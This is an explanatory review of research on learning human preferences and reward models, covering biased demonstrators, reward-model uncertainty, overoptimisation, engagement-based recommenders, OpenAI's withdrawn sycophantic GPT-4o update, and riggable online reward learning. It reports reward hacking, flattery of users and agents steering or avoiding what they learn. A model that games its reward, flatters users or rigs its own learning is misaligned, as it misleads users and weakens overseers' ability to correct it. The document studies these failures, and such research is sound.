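A machine might learn people's biases instead of guessing them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate biases from goals, so the machine needs other information. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried two sources in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). In one version the machine was first given tasks along with their true rewards, and in the other it started from the assumption that the demonstrator was close to rational. It then trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning. All the demonstrators were simulated. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the network was only an approximate planner, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit.

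Chan, Critch and Dragan also used simulated people in *Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference* (2021). They found that treating a systematic bias as random noise could be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping the prior. With the correct model of the bias, however, an irrational person could reveal more than a perfectly rational one. Alice's trip to the doughnut shop shows why. A rational person who walks to the café reveals only that she prefers it. If we know that Alice is naive and that k = 1, we can infer from her setting out for the café that she values it at more than 1.5 times a doughnut, and from her stopping on the way that she values it at less than 2 times a doughnut. Nobody knows a real person's biases this precisely, so the result shows why a good model is valuable more than it shows how to get one.

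### Limited foresight and unsettled preferences

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) apply one kind of bias, limited foresight, to real behaviour. Standard methods assume people plan indefinitely far ahead. Their method trains several planners that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps, with a rough estimate of the rewards after that. A separate network sets the weight of each planner in each situation, so the model can plan further ahead on an empty road than in traffic.

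One study tested a model that infers people's goals and how far ahead they plan, using data from 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. On street layouts and traffic scenarios that the model hadn't seen, it correctly predicted 64.7 per cent of the pedestrians' actions, compared with 54.9 per cent for the standard method. For the drivers, the figures were 71.8 and 62.9 per cent. The inferred depth of planning also correlated with participants' own reports of anxiety and impulsiveness, which suggests that it measures something real about them.

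The improvement came mostly from the model of planning, since the new method inferred a reward consistent with the one the standard method had found. The study is good evidence that people's foresight varies with the situation, but little evidence that the new method is better at inferring what they want.

People may also be unsure what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of a film service whose user is still trying out genres. The paper proves its results mathematically and uses no human data. If the user's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, the service can do nearly as well as she does by always recommending whatever she chose last. But the service can't reliably learn how much she likes each genre, because someone who slightly prefers thrillers and someone who loves them may both end up watching nothing else.

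The service can learn more if her choices approach the softmax rule, with a known β, as her estimates of her own tastes improve. She then keeps watching some comedies, and the service can estimate how much less she likes them than thrillers from how often she watches them. Its average error shrinks over time because her early experiments make up an ever smaller share of the record.

### An assistant that doesn't know what it is building

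Most of these experiments stop once the machine has inferred a goal. In *AssistanceZero: Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant that has to help while it is still uncertain about the goal. It works alongside a person in Minecraft without being told what the person is building. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, too many to give each one a probability.

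AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network to predict the person's next actions and the rewards for the assistant's own actions. It then uses these predictions to compare possible plans, with a search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. The assistant can therefore take into account what it will learn from the person's later actions, as the theory of assistance games requires.

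In simulation, the assistant outperformed others trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning without this kind of planning. In a study with real participants, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish their buildings. This is direct evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant in a fairly complex setting. However, the number of actions saved doesn't show whether the assistant's uncertainty was accurate, or whether it would defer to a person whose behaviour its model couldn't explain.

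## Experiments with uncertain reward models for language models

AssistanceZero stays uncertain about its partner's goal while it works, but developers usually train language models on a single estimate of what people want, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

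The reward model has learned only from the kinds of answer that people compared, and training can lead the language model to produce very different ones. Developers therefore penalise it for drifting from the starting model. It maximises

average reward − β × (Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model)

Here β is the strength of the drift penalty, not the rationality coefficient. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give two answers, and one scores a point more than the other. The best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 98 per cent of the time with β = 0.25. The strength of the penalty does not depend on how much evidence supports each score.

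### Measuring reward hacking with a gold model

To measure reward hacking, researchers need to know the true reward, but asking people to judge answers at every stage of training would be slow and expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model. They trained a proxy reward model on comparisons labelled by the gold model, and could then score answers with both models as they optimised against the proxy.

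The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score grew further away from it. For reinforcement learning, they fitted this curve:

gain in gold score = d × (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on factors such as the size of the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when the divergence is 20 and returns to zero when the divergence is 148. The gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak, whatever the constants.

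Larger language models gained less from this training but hacked the proxy about as much. The drift penalty raised the proxy score that a model could reach at a given divergence, but it didn't measurably raise the gold score, which represents true reward. A strong penalty can still stop a model before its gold score peaks.

Developers can also skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits this method, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of answers didn't prevent the decline. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length, so a model can still exploit a crude flaw without changing much.

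The amount of drift that is safe presumably depends on how much human feedback the reward model was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but didn't find a law for its effect, and that later work has often taken the proxy as given.

A gold model makes exact measurement possible, but it is also a neural network, so it may be easier for a proxy to imitate than a crowd of people. These experiments are therefore good evidence that optimising an imperfect reward model can eventually do harm, but weaker evidence about when that happens with human raters.

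### Ensembles and the errors they share

A single reward model gives a score with no indication of how reliable it is. Researchers can instead train an ensemble of reward models from different random starting points, and sometimes on different samples of the comparisons. The spread of their scores is a rough substitute for a posterior.

In 2023, Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores from an ensemble of reward models: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the last two, which are pessimistic, reduced reward hacking. It adds that Eisenstein and colleagues, also in 2023, reached similar conclusions but found that ensemble members can share the same errors. Taking the lowest score could do worse than averaging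 if the ensemble was small or its members were too alike.

Shared errors are hard to avoid because ensemble members usually learn from mostly the same comparisons and often start from the same network. If raters tend to prefer long answers regardless of content, every member can learn to reward length, and their agreement is then no evidence that length is good. Bayesian REX failed for a similar reason in the game Seaquest, where nearly all the sampled rewards gave too much weight to survival.

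Members can also appear to disagree when they don't, because the zero point of each member's scores is arbitrary, as it was for the features in Lavaland. Suppose one member scores two answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 11 and 10. Both rate the first answer one point higher than the second, but their scores for each answer are ten points apart, and a rule that takes the lowest score would never use the second member. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty, reduces this problem by training each member to keep its scores centred on zero, a step that many researchers overlook.

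### One formula for pessimism

Hahami and colleagues derive a formula that connects the three rules. Imagine an adversary who changes the probabilities of the possible rewards to make an answer look as bad as possible, but who pays a cost for departing from the machine's beliefs. If the machine gives reward rᵢ the probability pᵢ, the adversary chooses new probabilities qᵢ to minimise

Σ qᵢ rᵢ + β Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

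The sum on the left is the answer's expected reward under the adversary's probabilities. The other sum is their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the machine's. Setting the derivative for each qᵢ to zero, while keeping the total probability at 1, gives

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(−rᵢ/β) / Z, where Z = E[exp(−r/β)]

The adversary therefore shifts probability towards low rewards. Taking logarithms gives log(qᵢ/pᵢ) = −rᵢ/β − log Z. When we substitute this into the adversary's objective, the reward terms cancel and leave

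pessimistic reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

The language model then trains on this number instead of the ordinary score. Hahami and colleagues use the drift penalty as the adversary's β, so a model with more freedom to drift also has its uncertain answers scored more harshly. They do this for simplicity, and a developer could set the two separately.

Suppose eight reward models score an answer 2 and two score it −2. With β = 1, the expectation is 0.8 × exp(−2) + 0.2 × exp(2) = 1.59, so the pessimistic reward is −log 1.59 = −0.46. The adversary has raised the combined weight of the two low-scoring models from 20 to 93 per cent. If all ten models scored a second answer 0.5, the first answer would rank higher by mean reward, at 1.2, but lower by pessimistic reward.

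| Rule | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Exact pessimistic reward | −0.46 | −1.60 |
| Average minus variance/(2β) | −0.22 | −4.49 |
| Lowest score | −2.00 | −2.00 |

When β is very large, any departure from the machine's beliefs costs the adversary too much, and the formula gives the average. As β approaches zero, the lowest score dominates the expectation, and the formula gives the minimum. In between, we can expand it as a series:

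μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

Here μ is the mean, σ² is the variance and κ₃ measures how lopsided the distribution is. If the rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, every term after the variance is zero, so the variance rule is exact. Coste and colleagues treated the coefficient on the variance as a free parameter, whereas the formula sets it to 1/(2β).

The ten scores in the example are far from Gaussian, and their sample variance is 2.84. At β = 0.25 the variance rule subtracts 5.69 from the mean and gives −4.49, well below any member's score. The rule also penalises an answer when a few members score it unusually high. If eight members scored an answer 2 and the other two scored it 10, the variance rule at β = 1 would give −2.09, while the exact formula would give 2.22.

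Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 per cent with five members. The exact formula also has a weakness in small ensembles, since it can't return less than the lowest score any member gives. If all ten members wrongly score an answer 2, every rule in the table returns 2.

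This formula is cautious because it assumes an adversary. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version without one, β log E[exp(r/β)], by treating high reward as evidence that an answer is optimal. With the same ten scores and β = 1, it gives 1.78, which is above the average. A machine that maximised expected reward minus the drift penalty would use the average, consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's proof, so a developer who wants pessimism has to choose it separately.

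### How good the uncertainty estimates are

Hahami and colleagues offer a derivation, not an experiment, and their formula is only as good as the distribution that goes into it. *RewardUQ* tests four ways of estimating that distribution:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of one fixed language model;
- an ensemble of eight sets of adjustments to the language model itself;
- a single language model that switches off random parts of its network to produce 20 different scores;
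- a Bayesian posterior over the weights of one final layer.

Each method gives an answer a score and a margin of uncertainty. If one answer scores 1.5 ± 0.5 and another 0.2 ± 0.4, the ranges don't overlap, and *RewardUQ* counts the preference as confident. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the higher-scoring answer has a 79 per cent chance of being preferred. That chance is 60 per cent for the smallest plausible gap between the scores and 90 per cent for the largest.

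The reward models used Qwen 3 networks with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and learned from three datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the Bayesian final layer ranked highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on one dataset. The starting network mattered more than the method. The two methods that leave the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been trained to score answers on about 26 million comparisons.

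The predicted chances of winning were reasonably well calibrated, with average errors mostly below 10 percentage points. The bounds had smaller errors, but this is an easier test, because bounds of 0 and 100 per cent would never be wrong. *RewardUQ* therefore also ranks methods by how often they are confident when right and unconfident when wrong. Greater overconfidence limited the gains from larger models on this measure. All these results concern existing answers. *RewardUQ* doesn't train a language model against the reward models, so it can't show whether the estimates remain accurate once training favours answers that exploit their errors.

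*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use such estimates during training. It starts from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method that samples several answers to a prompt and compares each score with the group's average. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A helpful answer scores 8, and a long, repetitive one scores 20. The four answers in the group average 9, so GRPO discourages the helpful answer (−0.15) and strongly encourages the long one (+1.66).

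Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. They then check the ranges against ratings that they had held back from training, and choose a width at which about 90 per cent of the ranges contain the actual rating. During reinforcement learning, they multiply each answer's influence by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

The signal variance estimates how much the answers in the group differ in real quality, and the noise variance comes from the width of an answer's range. If the noise variance is nine times the signal variance, the answer keeps a tenth of its weight. In the example, this would stop the long answer from dominating. But the method compares scores with the ordinary average of 9, so it would still discourage the helpful answer.

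Pan and colleagues tested the ranges by selecting the half of the answers for which each method's predictions were most certain, then measuring how well the method predicted the ratings of those answers. The table gives the share of the variation in ratings that each method explained.

| Dataset | No uncertainty estimate | Ensemble | Best competing method | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
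| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.563 | 0.632 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.850 | 0.881 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

The new method did best on all three datasets, though only narrowly on the first two. Pan and colleagues claim in the abstract that it reduces reward hacking, but their experiments measure only how well the reward model predicts existing ratings. They leave broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work. Their guarantee of coverage assumes that new answers resemble those used to set the width of the ranges, but reinforcement learning changes the answers. They acknowledge that a severe change could make the ranges unreliable.

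### Choosing the best of many answers

Reward hacking can occur even without retraining the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. If the reward model's errors followed the same bell curve for every answer, a larger N would still help, because higher-scoring answers would be better on average, though by less than the difference in their scores. In practice, accuracy often rises with N and then falls, so the errors must be worse among the highest-scoring answers.

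In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalise answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to reproduce part of the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network's error is larger for unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward model's score. They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and trained the small network only on answers to school maths problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at N = 512.

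| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

On school maths, the penalty raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points. Generating fewer answers would have achieved part of this gain without any penalty. At its best N, the reward model alone reached 79.3 per cent, while the reward model with the penalty reached 82.6 per cent at its own best N.

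On the two harder tests, the penalty did better without the reward model than with it. The penalty is clearly useful there, but these results don't show good use of an uncertain reward. In one example, the reward model gave a very high score to a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, while the penalty favoured a short, correct one that followed it. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from choosing answers in a familiar format.

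Unfamiliarity also differs from uncertainty about the reward. An unusual answer could be excellent, and the reward model could have always overlooked an error that appears in familiar answers. The penalty worked best when it drew on what the reward model had learned. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's representation with that of a random network, accuracy on school maths at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9 per cent. Larger prediction networks reproduced the representation more accurately but tended to be worse at detecting bad answers, perhaps because they could reproduce it for unusual answers too.

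### What was conservative in "Pessimism's Paradox"

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that conservative training made later reward hacking worse. "Conservative" means that the language model stayed close to its starting point while it learned from a fixed set of comparisons. The experiment didn't use a pessimistic reward, so the result isn't direct evidence against pessimistic rewards.

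They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B directly on comparisons, using drift penalties of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each version further with reinforcement learning on school maths problems. The proxy reward was the average score of three smaller reward models, with no deduction for disagreement, and the true reward was the share of correct answers. Their measure of damage adds up the periods when the proxy reward had risen more than the true reward since the start. It came to 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 respectively, so the most conservative version did worst.

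This is weak evidence. The penalty in the later training also grew with the original one, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages. Sahoo and colleagues tested only three versions and report no repeated runs, and chance alone would put three results in increasing order one time in six.

The measure of damage is also hard to interpret. The gap between the proxy and the true reward was usually negative, which by their definition means that the true reward improved more than the proxy, but they read it the opposite way. In the least conservative version, the gap reached about −3 million. Their formula divides by the starting reward plus a tiny constant, so a gap this large could arise if the model began with no correct answers and later got about 36 per cent right. The measure of damage would leave out that improvement because it counts only positive gaps.

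Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training makes a model's answers less varied, which pushes them into regions where the reward models disagree and the proxy is easy to exploit. But the variety of the answers, measured by entropy, was almost the same in all three versions. The most conservative version's answers were also the closest to the reward models' training data. Disagreement among the reward models did rise, from 1.80 to 2.09. The proof in their appendix shows that a stronger drift penalty increases entropy, which contradicts the claim it is meant to support.

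It is still plausible that keeping a language model close to its starting model gives poor protection against a faulty reward, since Gao and colleagues also found little benefit from penalizing drift. A test of pessimism would train the same starting model in two ways, once on the average score of the three reward models and once on a pessimistic score, and compare the results.

### When raters want different things

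All the methods so far treat disagreement as a sign of ignorance, but people who know exactly what they want can also disagree. Suppose a user asks for feedback on an essay, and 60 per cent of raters prefer blunt over gentle feedback by 3 points, while the other 40 per cent prefer gentle feedback by 6 points. With a rationality coefficient of 1, raters in the majority choose the blunt feedback 95 per cent of the time, and the others almost never do. The blunt feedback wins 57 per cent of all comparisons.

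A single reward model that doesn't know who made each choice can reproduce this figure only by scoring the blunt answer 0.29 higher, because it averages people's choices rather than their rewards. If a point of reward means the same for everyone, the gentle answer is better by 0.6 points on average. A language model that starts out equally likely to give either answer, and trains on the learned reward with a drift penalty of 0.1, would give the blunt answer 95 per cent of the time, regardless of who asked.

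Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell studied this problem in 2023 under the name "hidden context", meaning facts that influence a rater's choice but are missing from the reward model's input. Their approach, distributional preference learning, predicts a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of one number.

More data can't remove this spread. *RewardUQ* sets out a standard way to divide uncertainty about the next rater's choice into two parts:

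total variance = variance between plausible models + average variance within each model

The variance between models is epistemic, because it comes from not knowing how often people choose the blunt answer. The variance within each model remains even if we know that frequency exactly, because we still can't tell what the next rater wants. Suppose every frequency is equally plausible at the start, and 6 of 10 raters then choose the blunt answer. The epistemic variance is 0.019 and the within-model variance is 0.224. If 600 of 1,000 raters choose it, the epistemic variance falls to 0.0002, but the within-model variance is 0.240.

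The members of an ensemble can therefore give nearly the same reward to an answer that many people dislike. With enough comparisons, every member would learn a gap of about 0.29, and the pessimistic formula would subtract almost nothing. If we instead applied the formula to the raters' own rewards, with the gentle answer set to zero and β to 1, the blunt answer would be worth −5.1, because the formula gives most of the weight to the people who dislike it. But this would be a decision about how to treat a minority rather than a correction for missing evidence.

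Most reward models can't make this distinction because, as *RewardUQ* explains, they assume that all the choices reflect a single fixed reward. Some alternatives add random variation to each answer's reward, which moves the predicted choices closer to 50 per cent. But if two answers each win half their comparisons with each other, the raters may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer one answer and half the other. If each rater chooses anonymously and only once, the data look the same in either case. Asking the same people again would help, because indifferent raters would often change their choice and those with strong preferences would not.

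Pan and colleagues' ranges of likely ratings mix the two kinds of uncertainty, since a range is wide if the reward model lacks evidence and also if raters disagree. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, measures the first by disagreement among value estimates and the second by disagreement among raters, then reduces the reward when either is high. Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent less reward hacking, but in grid worlds and simulated robots with artificial raters, not in language models. The method also assumes that larger errors in the reward come with more disagreement, which fails if everyone shares the same mistake.

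Reducing the reward may be the wrong response to the essay question, since it could lead to feedback that is neither blunt nor gentle and suits nobody. More comparisons from strangers wouldn't help either, but the language model could ask the user which kind of feedback they want.

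## Deployed systems that infer what users want from what they do

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see online, are the largest working example of inferring what people want from their behaviour. They drive most content consumption on social media, according to *How do recommender systems learn political opinions*. They learn mainly from engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time.

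PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reports that X, formerly Twitter, released the code for its main feed on 20 January 2026. According to X, a neural network predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post, and the post's score is a weighted combination of these probabilities. The weights act as a proxy reward.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, note that code Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking post A and a 0.1 per cent chance of replying to it, but a 1 per cent chance of liking post B and a 2 per cent chance of replying to it. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 27, A scores 0.13 and B scores 0.55, so B ranks higher even though she is ten times as likely to like A. If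 she replies to B only to say that it is wrong, the system treats her objection as a sign that she wants more such posts. Collecting more replies won't correct this error, because it is in the behavioural model.

### Asking users what they want to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether a feed built on engagement gives people what they say they want. They recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the page so that participants didn't see the tweets early. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like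 each one.

The chronological timeline is a useful comparison because it already reflects whom people choose to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in either timeline. The table shows how the engagement-based timeline differed from it, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
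| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Overall, participants only slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm had chosen, and they slightly preferred the chronological timeline's political tweets to the algorithm's. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a political tweet from the chronological timeline would be rated higher than one from the engagement-based timeline about 55 per cent of the time. But Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based timeline, so a designer who looked only at behaviour would have concluded that it was clearly better. The audit measured how people rated a feed designed to maximise engagement, but it didn't compare each participant's ratings with what that participant clicked on.

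Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person had rated highest, out of about twenty. It contained less anger and less hostility between political groups than the engagement-based timeline, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both timelines. With only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, there may have been few civil tweets from political opponents.

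People's stated preferences may also differ from their true reward, since they may give answers that make them look good. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. The audit is good evidence that engagement and stated preferences can diverge, but it can't show which is closer to what people really want.

Epstein and colleagues found a similar divergence on X in the autumn of 2024. They asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Users' values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30), but negatively with those the algorithm amplified (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

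Likes and reposts mostly matched people's values, but replies matched them less well, and for Democrats the correlation between replies and values was slightly negative. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which people reply to posts they object to and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They didn't test this causally, and replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, or about 65 of the 961 events they analysed.

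### Why longer visits can be worth less

A platform can misread engagement even if its only aim is to make users happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest finished it, when the guest was hoping the bowl would go away.

Their model divides a user into a considered self and an impulsive self. While the considered self is interested, each item is worth v to her on average. Each item also takes time that she could have spent on something else worth W. After each item, the considered self wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her, but the impulsive self still goes on to the next one with probability p. This gives

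average number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The considered self also decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if the average value would be negative. Suppose v = 4, W = 1 and q = 0.5, and the platform chooses content with a stronger and stronger pull on the impulsive self:

| p | Average number of items | Average value of a visit |
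|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.85 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

The engagement the platform measures nearly quadruples and then collapses. Until the collapse, her visits are as long as they would be with content she values more. With q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, for example, the average visit is again six items long, but it is worth 14 to her instead of 2. Even a complete record of visit lengths wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because the number of items after the first is the sum of two independent random waits, one depending on q and the other on p. Swapping q and p therefore leaves the whole distribution of lengths the same.

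Tempting content can be good for people. If more tempting content is also more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + 2p, the value of a visit rises from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls to zero at about p = 0.84, while visits keep getting longer. More engagement therefore indicates more value only up to p = 0.5.

Kleinberg and colleagues count the considered self's preferences as the real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can't supply this kind of normative assumption. The assumption seems reasonable for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but less so for someone who only thinks she ought to regret it. The model explains how a gap like the one in the Twitter audit could arise, but the audit doesn't confirm the model, because angry replies could produce a similar gap without anyone scrolling on impulse.

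Surveys can supply some of the missing information. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking people, as they watched short videos, how well each one matched their interests. By this standard, only 48.3 per cent of the interests that Meta's earlier rules inferred from behaviour were real. Milli and colleagues report that many platforms now predict survey answers to help rank content. But people answer surveys far less often than they click, so ranking still relies mostly on engagement.

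### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Language models can also learn from their users' reactions. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

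The longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI's training combines several reward signals, which cover things like correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

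For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while the ratings signal scores them 5 and 9. If ratings have 10 per cent of the weight, the honest answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If they have 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Training favours flattery once the weight on ratings passes one third, even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI doesn't give the real weights.

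OpenAI's tests didn't stop the launch. The model generally did well on the standard tests of behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

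The trial was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people favor flattery, a more flattering model will score better on both the trial and the reward signal.

OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, then spent about a day restoring the earlier version. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions and block a launch over behaviour problems even if user trials looked good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight in the feedback it uses, and to let users choose between several default personalities, because one default can't suit 500 million weekly users. Most of these changes improve how OpenAI checks a model. Letting users choose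 a personality goes further, because they can directly state a preference that ratings reveal poorly.

A case report like this can show that a failure happened and which tests missed it. It also gives good reason to think that the update as a whole caused the change, since the earlier version was more balanced. It can't show how much the ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. To separate the effects of the three changes, OpenAI would have to train a version with each of the eight combinations and measure its sycophancy. OpenAI reports no such comparison, saying only that each change "may have played a part", and it doesn't say how much more sycophantic the model became.

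### When a machine can influence what it learns

When a model learns from reactions to its own answers, its behaviour helps to determine the evidence. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study machines that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. They describe a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions after any history h of actions and observations. If the machine follows policy π, the reward function it can expect to learn is

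Σ_h P(h | π) × E[R | h]

The process is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy at every stage. Otherwise it is riggable, and the machine can steer what it learns towards a reward that is easier to earn.

In their example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker would give a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor would give 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", so a child who wants as much reward as possible asks the mother. Suppose asking her also loses the child a point, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. Under both reward functions, asking the mother is worse than asking the father, but the child asks her anyway to influence which function applies.

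An agent can also gain from not learning. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent in a small simulated grid where both parents would say "doctor" if asked. As long as the agent asked neither, it gave the banker and doctor careers a probability of one half each, so it went straight for the banker's reward, which it calculated was worth 4.9. Under the doctor's reward function, this was worth −0.1, while doing what the parents would have advised, without going to ask, would have earned 0.9.

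They call a process uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the world that the machine's actions can't change. If the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals such a fact. Bayes' rule has this property when the true reward is fixed and the machine models its evidence correctly. An observation can raise or lower the probability of a hypothesis, but on average the posterior equals the prior, whatever the machine does.

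The guarantee fails if the machine ignores its own influence on the evidence. Suppose the driver's car hides the long road on her map, so she takes the short road every day. If the machine still assumes that she is choosing between two roads, five trips raise the probability that only time matters to her from 0.5 to 0.997. A machine that accounted for the hidden road would learn nothing from those trips. The mistake could raise the first machine's score by its own measure, because the best road is worth 2 if only time matters and 1 if the school matters too.

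Armstrong and colleagues propose making the reward depend on what would have happened without the machine. For example, they imagine telling it to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the machine on. The machine could still write its own message, but it would learn nothing from doing so about what the person would have written. The idea worked in their grid, where it was easy to specify what the parents would have said. Working out what someone would have wanted from a feed she had never used would be much harder. They also warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, which is a problem for people who want machines to accept corrections.

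### Training on simulated users' approval

Training that reinforces whatever earns approval can lead a model to exploit the people who rate it, even if the model doesn't plan ahead. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developers had already trained to be safe. It talked to simulated users who wanted emotional support, help with a booking, advice about a risky choice or answers to political questions. A copy of the same model wrote the users' replies and gave their feedback, except in the risky-choice task, where GPT-4o-mini gave the feedback. The researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially positive or negative ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

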